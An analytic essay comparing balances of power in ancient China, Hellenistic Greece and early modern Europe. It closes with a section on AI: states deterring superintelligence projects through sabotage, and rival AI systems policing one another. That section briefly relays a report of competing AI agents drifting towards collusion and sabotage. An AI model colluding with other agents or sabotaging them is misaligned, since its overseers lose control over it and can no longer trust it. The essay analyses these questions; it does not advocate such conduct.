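China had a working balance for a long time. Hui dates the system from 656 BC, when the state of Qi led an alliance against its southern rival, Chu. Over the next three centuries or so, Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each tried to dominate and failed, some because others combined against them and some because they overreached. Hui compares this system with Europe's over the 320 years from 1495 to 1815. Someone who had watched China for its first 320 years, until 336 BC, would have seen no state dominate the others and might well have concluded that balances always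 return. The Chinese system lasted 435 years, and Europe's, counted from 1495, did not reach that age until 1930.

Qin had been one of the weaker great powers, and for centuries it mostly defended itself. From 356 BC its government replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit and ruled through a hierarchy that reached down to individual households. It gave land to the registered male population, taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence, and conscripted them. Soldiers who won received land and honours, and those who deserted faced torture or death. Hui counts 161 wars involving great powers before the reforms, of which Qin started 11, and 95 afterwards, of which it started 51.

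The other rulers had the idea of a balance. In the 330s and 320s BC strategists urged the weaker states to unite against Qin, a policy known as *hezong*. Zhang Yi, a diplomat, rightly told Qin's king not to worry about it, since "even blood brothers fight over money". Qin's six rivals attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded a state while it was fighting another. Its rivals formed only eight alliances in response to its 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of them, and the other three beat it, but not decisively.

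Part of the trouble was that the rulers could not tell which state to fear. Qi looked stronger than Qin until 288 BC, and four years later an alliance crushed it. Qin was unmistakably the greatest danger only after that, and by then most of its rivals were too weak to do much about it. Zhao still had a good army, but in 279 BC it agreed to leave Qin alone while Qin attacked Chu. Zhao fought only when Qin invaded its own territory in 262 BC. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system.

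Qin also used bribes and false promises to keep its enemies apart. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he would break with Qi. When he did, Qin gave him only six *li*. He attacked Qin twice in revenge, with poor plans, and lost 600 *li* of Chu's own land. In 247 BC an alliance under a single general from Wei drove Qin's army back. Qin then bribed officials at the court of Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks that unification became more or less inevitable only after this.

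An example with invented numbers shows why a series of small conquests is hard to stop. Seven states each have a strength of 15, and one of them takes one unit from a neighbour in each successful campaign. No single campaign is worth a general war to the other states. Yet after 38 victories the conqueror has 53 units and the other six have 52 between them, so it is stronger than all of them combined. This result depends on the conqueror being able to use what it takes. If it had to leave nine-tenths of each gain in garrisons, the same 38 victories would add less than four units to its field army. Qin won 47 of the wars it started, and its officials could turn a conquered district into a source of taxes and soldiers, which is why Hui gives so much weight to the reforms.

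Qin conquered the last six rival states between 230 and 221 BC, each of which fought alone. A follower of Waltz might reply that he predicted only that balances return, not that each one survives. Qin's dynasty did collapse in 206 BC, but the Han and later dynasties rebuilt the empire, so this reply works only if a balance can take a very long time to return.

The Chinese case is awkward for Butterfield too. *Hezong* was an explicit doctrine of combining against a dominant power, and rulers who knew it still failed to act on it in time. But the doctrine covered only resistance to Qin, and it did not stop them from weakening one another by taking each other's land. Some thinkers taught that a ruler should use force only to uphold a moral order, but the strategists who advised governments ignored them. The English School can therefore say that China had the separately sought kind of balance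 without the jointly maintained kind. This explanation fits what happened, but it does not explain why Qin's reforms worked so much better than anyone else's.

### The Greeks invite Rome

Some Greeks saw the danger from the west early. According to Polybius, a politician named Agelaus told a peace conference at Naupactus in 217 BC that whoever won the war between Rome and Carthage would not be content with Italy and Sicily. He urged the Greeks and Philip V of Macedon to stop fighting each other. They made peace, but six years later Agelaus's own people, the Aetolians, allied with Rome against Philip.

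In his chapter on this period in Kaufman and colleagues' book, the historian Arthur Eckstein focuses on a crisis in about 201–200 BC. Egypt, one of the three great Greek kingdoms, had a child on the throne. Philip and Antiochus III, the Seleucid king in Asia, faced the same choice as the king of Brome when the child inherited Arden, and they chose to take the provinces. Polybius says they agreed to divide Egypt's possessions, although some historians doubt they made a formal pact.

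Two smaller states, Rhodes and Pergamum, were already fighting Philip and could not beat him alone, so they sent envoys to Rome, which had just defeated Carthage. From their position this was sensible balancing, because Philip was close and Rome was far away. Under the world-history project's coding rule, it looks more like bandwagoning, since Rome went on to dominate the whole Mediterranean. Kaufman and colleagues note that a state may reasonably join a stronger but more distant power against a nearer one, and then find that it has helped the stronger power overcome its most serious rival.

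The two strongest Greek kings, Philip and Antiochus, never fought Rome together, and Rome defeated each in turn. Antiochus pursued his own conquests while Rome beat Philip in 197 BC. The Aetolians, who had fought on Rome's side, felt cheated of their reward and invited Antiochus into Greece. Philip, Rhodes and Pergamum then helped Rome against him, and in 188 BC Rome made him give up most of Asia Minor. Twenty years later it abolished the Macedonian monarchy.

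The Greeks failed to balance against Rome because they had nearer enemies, and each time some of them had a good short-term reason to side with Rome. Rome could also lose battles that would have finished a Greek kingdom, because it drew soldiers from the Italian peoples it had defeated earlier. The Greeks shared a culture, and ignorance explains little of their failure, since Agelaus had described the danger before Rome had an army in Greece.

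Rome and Qin together show that rulers can understand the danger, try to combine against it and still lose. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject, the political scientist Daniel Nexon thought that one might rescue a "weak" version of the realist account. He explained in a blog post about the review, Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, that this version keeps the pressures Waltz described but separates them from Waltz's predictions about how the system will turn out. This seems a fair reading of the Chinese evidence, where intense pressure to compete helped produce the state that ended the competition. But it gives up most of what made Waltz's theory interesting, because many theories that expect hegemony accept the same pressures.

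### Coalitions in Europe, on land and at sea

In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Jack Levy and William Thompson (2007) statistically compare Europe's coalitions with those against the leading sea powers. They report that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony in Europe, but not against leading land powers that fell short of this.

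This threshold is consistent with Vattel's definition, which concerns the power to dictate rather than mere superiority. It is also consistent with self-interest, since a ruler has little reason to fight a war against a neighbour who cannot conquer him. The finding confirms that Europe's record differed from China's, but it does not show which of the two explanations is correct.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, studied coalitions over the last five centuries and found far less balancing against the leading sea power than against the leading land power. When naval power became more concentrated, the coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. States formed more and larger alliances with the leading sea power than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.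 They conclude that the lack of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War, which Waltz found unnatural, should not have puzzled anyone.

Continental governments complained about British naval hegemony but combined against it much less readily than against a would-be master of the Continent. These were largely the same governments, with the same culture and the same doctrine of the balance of power. If the doctrine had been their main motive, one would expect it to have moved them against Britain as well. The English School could answer that the doctrine covered only the Continent, but that limit would itself need explaining. The obvious explanation is that a navy, unlike an army, cannot capture an inland capital such as Vienna.

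Levy and Thompson suggest that the theory may also hold for some self-contained continental systems outside Europe. China is a problem for this suggestion. It was a continental system, and Qin, which conquered it, was a land power that wanted territory, yet effective coalitions against Qin were rare and came too late.

### What else could explain Europe's record

Geography is the simplest possible explanation. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, argued that western Europe's mountains and surrounding seas make it hard to conquer. Hui replies that the lands Qin unified also had natural barriers, including the Qin and Taihang mountains and three great rivers. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in their cases. The sea slowed Persia's advance into Greece, but the Romans used the Mediterranean as a transport route. Still, Hui's own account of Napoleon's defeat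 relies heavily on Britain's wealth, which Napoleon could not seize because his army could not cross the Channel. Geography may have mattered more by protecting one rich opponent than by making conquest harder in general.

Hui's preferred explanation is that European rulers were bad at conquest. Hui calls the long contest between the kings of France and the Habsburgs a balance of "relative weaknesses". Both hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices, which raised money or troops quickly but weakened the state later. When the pay ran out, the soldiers mutinied. A ruler in this position could win a war and still be unable to hold what he had won.

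On this account, European competition should have become more dangerous once governments learned to tax and conscript efficiently, and it did. Prussia and Russia reformed and joined Austria in dividing Poland. Revolutionary France introduced mass conscription, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to mastering the Continent. But he depended on allies for half of the 600,000 men he took to Russia in 1812. King Zheng of Qin had raised an army of the same size entirely from his own subjects to attack Chu, although all the Warring States together had only about 20 million people, compared with perhaps 25 million in France. Napoleon lost much of his strength when his allies deserted him.

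This explanation is persuasive for the period before 1789 but weaker afterwards, when several European states could mobilise on a larger scale than Qin had, yet none conquered the rest. Hui attributes the failure of the Axis powers in the Second World War to a rough match between stronger conquerors and stronger coalitions, which is true but describes the result more than it explains it.

Kaufman and colleagues take up another answer, from the German historian Ludwig Dehio. He thought Europe kept its balance because new powers from the edges, above all Russia and the United States, kept entering to oppose whoever was winning at the centre. This explains the twentieth century better than weak administration does. But outsiders do not always preserve a balance. Rome also entered the Greek system from its edge, at the request of states that wanted protection, and it stayed as their master. Dehio's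 explanation needs a further reason why Russia and the United States did not do the same to Europe, which may be partly that there were two of them.

Hui observes that European rulers seldom broke diplomatic rules against each other as openly as Qin did. In 341 BC, Qin's commander invited his opponent from Wei to discuss peace and then took him prisoner. She accepts that shared norms may explain the difference, but weakness may also explain it. A European conqueror who expected to need the defeated state as an ally could not slaughter its army as Qin did to those it beat. If norms of restraint developed because nobody was strong enough to do without them, they may have been more a result of the balance than a cause of it.

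The failures in China and the Mediterranean show that anarchy and the wish to survive are not enough for a lasting balance, so Europe must have had something else. They cannot show whether this was its norms, because Europe also differed from China in its armies, finances, coastline and neighbours. To say that the norms made the difference, one would want to compare systems with and without a norm of balance that were otherwise alike, and the eight case studies don't provide such pairs.

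States can share norms without sharing a norm of balance. David Kang's chapter on East Asia describes a stable, hierarchical order between 1300 and 1900, with China at its head and Korea and Vietnam under the suzerainty of the Ming emperors. Kang explains this order partly by China's power and by trade, and partly by ideas about China's place. Governments can share a culture in which one state is expected to lead, and this would help a hegemon. Wight's cultural unity could therefore support either hegemony or a balance, depending on the content of the shared ideas.

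Hui's account also affects where to look for norms of restraint within Europe. A king whose unpaid army was about to mutiny had to stop, so his moderation is poor evidence of a norm. Rulers who had the money and troops to go further would provide better evidence, and in Europe they mostly came after the administrative reforms of the eighteenth century.

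## Whether European rulers restrained themselves

Historians can seldom be sure why a ruler stopped, even when he could have gone further. But self-interest explains some kinds of behaviour less easily than others.

An appeal to the balance of power is better evidence of restraint when the ruler making it gives something up. A king does so when he cites the balance to refuse a crown for his own grandson, but not when he cites it against a rival's marriage. Moderation towards a defeated enemy also counts, if the victor could have taken more and had no selfish reason to hold back. Rulers who share a practice should also roughly agree on what breaches it, even when the offender is on their own side.

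Any of these signs can mislead. A ruler may give up something he values because there is an army at his frontier, and governments can agree on what a breach is and then commit one. The settlement of Utrecht, which ended the War of the Spanish Succession, is a good case because its makers wrote the balance of power into the treaties and explained what they meant by it.

### A crown for a grandson

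Louis XIV faced almost exactly the choice in the example. Charles II of Spain had no children, and both the French Bourbons and the Austrian Habsburgs had claims to his throne through marriage. Louis wrote to his ambassador in London in February 1699, in a letter Andersen quotes, that Europe would be alarmed to see his power rise above Austria's. He added that the emperor had grown stronger too, so it was in the general interest for France to be able to counterbalance him. In 1700 he agreed with England and the Dutch to partition the Spanish lands, with most going to Archduke Charles, a Habsburg.

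Charles II died that autumn and left everything to Louis's grandson Philip. Louis accepted and broke the partition treaty, so his concern for the balance lasted only until it required his family to give up Spain. He did have an excuse, because the will gave the whole inheritance to the archduke if Louis refused it, according to Oxford University Press's *The peace of Utrecht and the balance of power* (2014). The emperor had rejected the partition, so if Louis had kept his promise, his rival might have taken everything.

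### What the renunciations said

The peace depended on an exchange of renunciations. Philip kept Spain but gave up his place in the French succession. His brother, the duke of Berry, and his uncle, the duke of Orléans, gave up theirs in the Spanish succession. *Treaty of Utrecht, 31 March-11 April 1713*, the treaty between Britain and France on primarydocuments.ca, includes their declarations in full.

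Philip called the balance of power a "fundamental and perpetual maxim". Berry wrote more precisely that kingdoms should keep a certain proportion, so that the weaker could unite to defend themselves against the more powerful and support themselves against their equals. Vattel defined the balance similarly nearly half a century later. Orléans gave a reason for it that a realist would accept. Without an equilibrium, he wrote, states either suffer from the weight of their own greatness or provoke their neighbours into allying to attack them.

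All three princes also agreed to exclude the Habsburgs from Spain. If Philip's line died out, the Spanish crown would go to the duke of Savoy, because adding Spain to Austria's lands would make Austria too formidable. The settlement applied the principle to the family whose claim the allies had been fighting for.

The princes also stated in advance what would count as a breach. Philip accepted that if he or his descendants ever tried to seize France by force, their war would be unjust and a war against them would be just. Berry and Orléans accepted the same rule about Spain. In the second article of their own treaty that July, Britain and Spain declared that peace in Europe depended on preserving the balance of power.

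But they did not trust each other to keep the agreement. Philip swore on the gospels that he would never ask for a release from his oath, then swore a second oath in case somebody granted him one anyway. Others had reason to worry about the French royal family. Louis's wife had renounced her rights to Spain when she married, but many considered her renunciation invalid because Spain never paid the dowry on which it depended, as Heraldica's *The Renunciations of 1713* explains.

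Britain was behind these declarations. Philip said he was acting of his own free will, but in the same document he mentioned that England had "insisted on" the exchange. According to Heraldica, France resisted as much as it could, and the British were ready to resume the war. The one alternative they offered was that Philip could keep his French rights if he gave up Spain for most of Italy, and could unite those lands with France if he inherited its throne. Louis begged him to accept. Philip refused to leave his Spanish subjects, and in June 1712 both kings gave in.

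Philip's renunciation of the French throne was a real sacrifice. After several deaths in the royal family, the heir to France was a two-year-old boy, and Philip would have been next in line. The First President of the Parlement of Paris, the court that registered royal acts, warned Louis that the renunciation was "absolutely opposed to the fundamental Laws of the State". Louis replied that he understood this as well as anyone but had tried every other way to get peace. Most rulers in Europe held their titles by hereditary right, so overriding it for the sake of the balance was a considerable step. But France and Spain made this sacrifice under threat, and the government that demanded it gave up nothing comparable.

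### Who gained

Britain gained a great deal from the peace. France had to demolish the fortifications of Dunkirk and fill in its harbour at its own expense. It gave up Hudson Bay, Nova Scotia, Newfoundland and its part of St Christopher. It recognised the Protestant succession to the British throne and promised not to seek better trading terms in Spanish America than it had under Charles II.

*Oxford, Bolingbroke, and the Peace of Utrecht* describes how the British ministry forced the treaties through against its allies' wishes. Britain had recognised the Habsburg claim to the whole Spanish empire since 1703, but the Habsburgs received only the southern Netherlands and part of Spain's other possessions.

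Self-interest explains most of these terms, as it does Britain's switch from the Habsburg candidate to the Bourbon one. The Tories, who came to power in 1710, also had domestic reasons for wanting peace. Their supporters paid the land tax that financed the war, and they distrusted the bankers and traders who backed the rival Whigs. They had been suspicious of the balance of power, which they regarded as a Whig excuse for fighting on the Continent, but Andersen observes that they became the most active users of the idea once in office. They reached a secret agreement with France in 1711 and ordered their commander, the duke of Ormond, to stop supporting the allied armies.

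The Tories' terms were milder than those of the Whigs, who had wanted Louis XIV to help remove his grandson, Philip V, from Spain. France was not thoroughly defeated. Philip had recovered Madrid in 1710, the French had halted an invasion, and the war was approaching a stalemate. Britain may therefore have offered milder terms because it could not get harsher ones, rather than out of moderation.

Self-interest doesn't explain quite everything. Britain could have demanded that France and Spain stay apart because it wanted them to, but the settlement stated a general principle and applied it to Austria as well. The British may have thought that other governments would accept a principle more readily than a British demand, but this only makes sense if those governments already gave the principle some weight.

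### Consensus at the congress

Andreas Osiander compared the major European peace congresses from Westphalia in 1648 to Paris in 1919. He argued that a settlement lasts when the participants share basic assumptions about who belongs to the international system and how it should be arranged. He wrote that the system "exists exclusively in the mind". In his account, the balance of power was the "consensus notion" that allowed the governments at Utrecht to agree. Ian Clark, who writes from an English School perspective, similarly thinks that international society accepted the balance as a principle of legitimacy at Utrecht, and that narrow self-interest cannot explain the treaty.

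This is the best support for the English School's reading of Utrecht, but the consensus was incomplete. According to the encyclopedia entry *Utrecht, Peace of (1713)*, five of the allies recognised Philip's renunciation in 1713, but Austria and the Empire did not. Andersen also complains that Osiander attributes everything to shared ideas without explaining where they came from or what people did with them.

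Andersen instead traces how the balance-of-power argument was used. In 1701 a pro-Habsburg pamphlet, *The Fable of the Lion's Share*, claimed that only Austrian rule over all the Spanish lands could restore the balance, and urged England to lead the effort. But when Archduke Charles, the Habsburg claimant to Spain, unexpectedly became emperor in 1711, the same principle became an argument against his claim. Jonathan Swift's *The Conduct of the Allies*, which sold 11,000 copies in two months, accused him of sacrificing the alliance to his private passions.

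The Austrians answered by quoting their opponents' old speeches. Their publicist Jean Dumont cited Queen Anne's 1703 statement that there could be no balance unless Austria recovered Spain. He also printed a family tree to prove the emperor's hereditary right. The two arguments fit together poorly, because the other governments wanted the balance to override hereditary right. An anonymous pamphleteer asked the Austrian envoy, Count Sinzendorf, whether too much power was dangerous only when somebody else had it.

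Andersen concludes that Austria had trapped itself by using the language of the balance for years and treating Britain as the authority on it. When the British changed their minds about what the balance required, Austria had no effective reply. This convincingly explains how Austria lost the argument, but it does not show that the argument decided the outcome. Once British troops had stopped fighting, the French beat the remaining allies at Denain in July 1712. Without his richest ally, the emperor would probably have had to settle in the end, even if his pamphleteers had argued better.

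He finds more broadly that the idea had its effects through people's use of it in disputes, not through governments continually measuring power and reacting to it. Austria's large conquests from the Ottomans after 1683 provoked no coalition, and French and Austrian ministers agreed in 1699 that expansion in eastern Europe did not concern the balance. This is awkward for Waltz but does not help the English School much. In the 1670s and 1680s, when the phrase was still new in English politics, pamphleteers presented the balance as a six-hundred-year-old national tradition. Some apparent evidence of an established practice was therefore an attempt to persuade people that the practice existed.

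### Two tests after Utrecht

For a generation after 1713, France and Britain worked together to uphold the settlement. When Philip tried to recover Spain's lost Italian lands, France went to war with him in 1719, although it had spent more than a decade fighting to keep him on his throne. The war is not clear evidence of self-restraint, because the regent of France, the duke of Orléans, had a strong personal interest in the settlement. Berry had since died, and if the child king Louis XV died too, Orléans would inherit France, provided that Philip's renunciation held.

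A clearer test came in 1740, when the emperor died and left the Habsburg lands to his daughter Maria Theresa. Her treasury was almost empty and her army was in poor condition, so her position was much like that of the child who inherits Arden. Most of the great powers had promised to respect her succession, but Frederick II of Prussia invaded her province of Silesia within two months, and France and Bavaria soon joined the attack. Frederick had inherited a full treasury and a large, well-trained army, so he was free to choose whether to take the province.

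Some of Frederick's supporters rejected the balance of power altogether. *The Balance of Power in International Law* (1979) mentions one of them, Justi, who argued in 1758 that the balance expressed envy and was not a stable basis for peace.

The historian Paul Schroeder thought that balancing in the eighteenth century was typically competitive and made rulers less secure. If one state gained, the others demanded compensation, and a ruler who expected his neighbours to expand had to expand as well. Rulers often used alliances to acquire territory. On this account, rulers knew the rules of the balance, and their insecurity came partly from following them.

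The partitions of Poland support him. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each annexed part of a neighbour that threatened none of them, and agreed that their shares should be equal. After the Poles adopted a constitution in 1791 that might have strengthened their state, Russia and Prussia took more of its territory. By 1795 the three powers had divided what was left. If they had valued the balance as protection for independent states, they should have welcomed a stronger Poland. They instead followed the rule on Wight's list that allows great powers equal gains at the expense of the weak.

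English School writers can reply that a norm can exist even if people break it, and that Britain did support Maria Theresa, who lost Silesia but kept most of her inheritance. Bull could add that he expected the balance to preserve the system rather than every state in it. These points are sound but only a partial answer, because a realist would also expect Maria Theresa's enemies to meet resistance, and would not need Bull's theory to explain why they attacked her.

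### A different kind of order after 1815

Schroeder thought statesmen abandoned this competition after the Napoleonic Wars. He argued that the order of 1815 rested on respect for treaties, mutual obligations and the willingness of states to restrain their allies. He also argued that Britain and Russia were too strong for it to be a balance of power in the old sense.

The treatment of France fits his account well. The allies occupied Paris in 1814 and again in 1815, so they could have taken much more. After the first defeat they left France its frontiers of 1792. After the second, they imposed an indemnity and a temporary occupation and reduced the frontiers to roughly those of 1790, but they rejected Prussian demands for larger losses. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, wrote that it was not the allies' business to collect trophies. By 1818 they had withdrawn their troops and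 readmitted France to the great powers.

Even here the victors had selfish reasons to be moderate. In January 1815 Britain and Austria had signed a secret alliance with France because they feared Russia and Prussia, and they could hardly use France as a counterweight if they broke it up.

Tsar Alexander I is perhaps a better example of restraint. When the Greeks rebelled against the Ottoman Empire in 1821, he had a large army, a religious cause and a good opportunity to expand. Austria and Britain urged him to put the great powers' alliance first, and he did not go to war. His motives were mixed, since he also feared that helping the Greek rebels would encourage revolution elsewhere, but he gave up a likely gain after other governments had appealed to a common obligation. His successor fought the Ottomans in 1828.

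If Schroeder is right, the English School has a better case for the decades after 1815 than for the century that Butterfield admired. The School's supporters may reply that Schroeder has described a jointly maintained balance under another name, since by Vattel's definition there was still a balance as long as neither Britain nor Russia could dictate to everyone else. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but it also matters which norm restrained the rulers. Alexander's friends appealed to the alliance and its treaties more than to any principle about the distribution of power.

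### The phrase as propaganda

In 1953 the political scientist Ernst Haas sorted uses of "balance of power" by what the speaker was trying to do. Some were describing or analysing events, others were recommending a policy, and many were making propaganda for something they wanted for other reasons. The Tories' conversion to the balance in 1710 is easy to read as propaganda of this kind.

Schroeder found many similar cases in the published diplomatic records of the nineteenth century. Count Bernstorff, Prussia's ambassador in London, attacked the British in 1859 for failing to defend the settlement of 1815 in Italy. Two years later he thought an Austrian recovery would gravely threaten Prussia, and in 1862 he urged Bismarck to make war on Denmark for Prussian gains. In one volume of French documents from just before the First World War, Schroeder counted eighteen references to equilibrium.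 Sixteen concerned the Balkans, and all of these were about keeping Bulgaria weak, either by limiting its gains or, after its defeat in 1913, by preventing its recovery, which was the opposite of moderation towards the defeated.

The English School's best reply is that even insincere appeals to the balance presuppose a recognised standard. The Tories would have had no reason to invoke the balance if nobody cared about it. After they lost power, their opponents used the same standard against them. The new Parliament impeached the earl of Oxford and Viscount Bolingbroke, the ministers most responsible for the peace, and their accusers said they had betrayed the balance for private interests. From 1726 to 1867 the phrase "balance of power" also appeared in the annual act that authorised the British army.

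This reply preserves the claim that the balance was a public standard, but it doesn't show that the standard restrained anyone. A ruler could exploit other people's belief in the balance without respecting it himself. Governments that wanted only to check their rivals would also have needed a common language to recruit allies, so propaganda about the balance would be expected even if each government sought it separately.

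The standard may have had a smaller effect by making some claims harder to defend. Austria could not easily ask others to fight for an inheritance that would have made it as dangerous as France. But a ruler who needed no allies, or could offer them a share of the spoils, had little reason to care whether his case was convincing.

Treaties also suggest that the principle was real but limited. Oxford University Press notes that eighteenth-century treaties rarely mention the balance directly, and that nearly all the references concern royal successions. In those cases, the balance could override inherited rights. *The Balance of Power in International Law* reports that jurists never agreed on its status. Some considered it part of the law of nations or a condition for having such a law, while others thought it an obstacle to a law based on anything better than force.

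### Outside Europe

Edward Keene, a historian of international thought, argued that the English School had described only half of the modern international order. Within Europe, rulers came to recognise one another as sovereign equals and to tolerate their differences. Outside Europe, the same governments took some sovereign powers from local rulers and left them others, and justified this as the spread of civilisation.

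In 1713 the European powers followed one set of rules among themselves and another overseas. While they were working out how to keep any one king from becoming too strong, France transferred Nova Scotia and the lands around Hudson Bay to Britain without the consent of the people who lived there. Spain also gave an English company a thirty-year contract that year to import enslaved Africans into its American colonies.

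Butterfield and Bull could answer that they never claimed more, since a club like Butterfield's may have rules for its members that don't protect anyone else. This narrows the English School's claim without refuting it.

Keene's evidence also suggests another explanation for what restraint there was. Britain could leave France and Spain largely intact in Europe partly because it was gaining territory and trade elsewhere, and Russia, Prussia and Austria could avoid fighting one another over Poland by dividing it. If rulers spared each other because they could expand by taking from outsiders, their restraint depended on having outsiders to exploit, and Poland's partition shows that a European state could become one of them.

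## Whether rival AI systems could balance one another without shared norms

A balance of power in artificial intelligence (AI) can mean two things. In one, states or firms try to stop each other from gaining a decisive lead in AI. The parties are familiar, and AI is a new source of strength, as navies once were. In the other, the AI systems are themselves the parties, and each restrains the others. Either kind of balance could exist without the other. Two governments could deter each other even if their AI systems never interacted, and rival AI systems could check one another within a single country.

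### States balancing over AI

The most developed proposal for states is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence named and described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work. A state that built such a system might be able to dictate to everyone else if it kept control of it, and would endanger everyone if it did not. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that foresees this has reason not to start.

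Rivals could escalate from spying to hidden sabotage, such as bribing an insider to tamper with the training data. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its data centres by building them underground, because construction might take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

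Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states seek a balance separately, each for its own safety, much as in Waltz's theory. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default condition and think it needs no long treaty negotiations, as long as states "collectively recognize their strategic situation".

Yet Hendrycks and colleagues do not trust the default to last by itself. They point to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences, and want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify data centres. They also want governments to tell each other which acts would provoke which response, build data centres away from cities and accept inspections. A government that deliberately leaves its own data centres exposed is restraining itself, so the proposal has some features of a jointly maintained balance. But it doesn't require governments to see the balance as a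 common good, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the arrangement will eventually give way to slow development under joint supervision.

In Bull's terms, MAIM uses the methods of deterrence for the purpose of a balance, which is to prevent preponderance, but it doesn't require rough equality. A state with a tenth of the leader's chips could still deter it by threatening its data centres. Nuclear powers retaliate after an attack, whereas a state using sabotage has to act before its rival has attacked anyone, and so has to judge the rival's intentions. The British seizure of the Danish fleet is therefore a closer precedent than nuclear retaliation.

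That judgement is a weak point, because a state can expect sabotage if any one of its rivals finds its project unacceptable. Suppose each of five rivals has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 41 per cent. Inspections that cut each rival's chance of error to 2 per cent would reduce the combined chance to about 10 per cent.

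*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising because it slows both sides down rather than speeding them up, as a race would. But it argues that deterrence would probably only delay the most advanced systems, and that it risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only way left to stop them, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

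Writers who apply the English School to AI also concentrate on states. Ndzendze and Marwala's *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* (2023) uses Bull's distinction between system and society to explain why governments form "AI communities" with their allies and shut others out. They think the School still has to account for technology companies, which can play states off against each other. Iskandar, Rasyida and Pradana's *Artificial Intelligence in International Society* (2026) sorts the politics of AI by Wight's three traditions: rivalry between the United States and China, shared regulation, and appeals to human solidarity. They note that AI brings "non-human agency" into international law, but the relations they explain are between states. Neither work extends the School's ideas by analogy to AI systems as parties to a balance of power.

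### Brin's case for many rivals

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has argued that people would be safer with many powerful AI systems that compete than with a few that don't. He made the case in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* and later returned to the subject at book length in *AIlien Minds* (Brin, 2026). When the WIRED essay appeared, he complained in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) that almost everybody assumed AI would be a corporate slave, an ever-expanding blob or a single all-powerful machine. He thought these futures resembled feudalism, chaos and despotism, and that all three would end badly.

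He first argues that human regulators will not be able to follow systems that think much faster than they do, but that other AI systems might, because "the watchers are made of the same stuff as the watched". If the systems grow more intelligent, so do their watchers. A fixed code of ethics does not improve in this way, and a clever system can look for loopholes in it, as powerful people always have.

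He also appeals to history in an essay for Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Future Is Not Determined by AI's Capabilities*, calling this kind of competition the only method that ever tamed human predators. Lawyers expose each other's errors in court, and companies and scientists do much the same in their own fields. According to IEET's *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, citizens who do not understand science or finance are already reassured when they see experts holding each other to account.

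Brin would therefore encourage AI systems to become separate individuals "of relatively equal competitive strength". Each would have a registered name, and those that exposed wrongdoing would earn more memory or processing power. People would not have to define every offence in advance. Like Fénelon's argument, Brin's is appealing because it does not rely on the strongest being virtuous.

But Brin's historical examples come from societies with governments, not from anarchy. A lawyer who cheats may lose his licence, and a company that breaks a contract may have to pay damages, because both are subject to a government. Greece and China, which had no such government, each eventually fell to a single conqueror. Brin sees this difficulty and, in a passage in Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, imagines great AI minds contending "politely, and under civil rules". In *Contemplating Artificial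 Intelligence*, Brin (2026) adds that somebody has to create the regulations, or every competitive system "quickly dissolves and fails". He is thus closer to Bull than to Waltz, since he expects rivalry to protect people only within an order that the rivals accept.

Such an order resembles a jointly maintained balance. European history suggests that the parties would have to know roughly how strong the others are, communicate with them and recognise them as members of the order. They would also have to believe they could survive a defeat, and restrain themselves when they win.

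### Strength and promises

AI systems might judge one another's strength better than European governments did. Much of their power depends on computer chips, which people can count. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power that went into an AI model and its performance on standard tests. AI systems could also examine each other's code. European governments kept some of their strength secret for fear of helping an enemy. An AI inspector could ease this problem if it reported only whether a system complied with an agreement.

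Inspection has limits, however. As Hendrycks and colleagues put it, developers grow a large AI model and then examine what it can do. They do not write it rule by rule, so a rival might read every number in the model and still not know how it would behave in a crisis.

The distribution of power might also change much faster. If two systems start equal, and one doubles its strength every four months and the other every five, the first will be about one and a half times as strong after a year. Two kings whose revenues grew at three and two per cent a year would need more than forty years to open the same gap. Speed would also help the defenders, and might ease Butterfield's worry that coalitions form too late. AI systems could exchange the necessary messages in seconds, although finding more chips and electricity would take longer.

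Easy communication can weaken a balance as well as support it, because it lets AI systems conspire as quickly as they form coalitions. Brin's scheme depends on the systems preferring to expose each other, but Brin (2026) himself relays a report of competing AI agents drifting towards collusion and sabotage.

AI systems may have their greatest advantage over states in making binding promises. In the example with five powers, such promises were enough to produce a coalition from self-interest alone. A program could show a rival its instruction to join the coalition if the rival does, whereas a king could not let others inspect his mind. It could also put up collateral that it would lose if it broke its promise, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user with some independence.

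Letting a rival examine a system's code makes the system's promise credible only if the rival can confirm that this is the code that is running. The promise may also bind only one copy of the system, and the firm that owns the system can retrain it the next day. Collateral avoids some of these problems, but somebody has to hold it and decide whether there was a breach, and if the systems all rely on the same holder, they already have a common institution.

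### Who counts as a party

European rulers generally knew who the other rulers were. It is less clear who the parties are among AI systems, because anyone with a system's files can copy it in seconds, and a thousand copies might count as a thousand parties or only one. Brin proposes giving each system a "soul kernel", a core kept in one identifiable piece of hardware. Others could query the kernel before doing business and refuse to deal with any system that lacked one. He prefers hardware because he expects later systems to be able to forge a purely digital identity.

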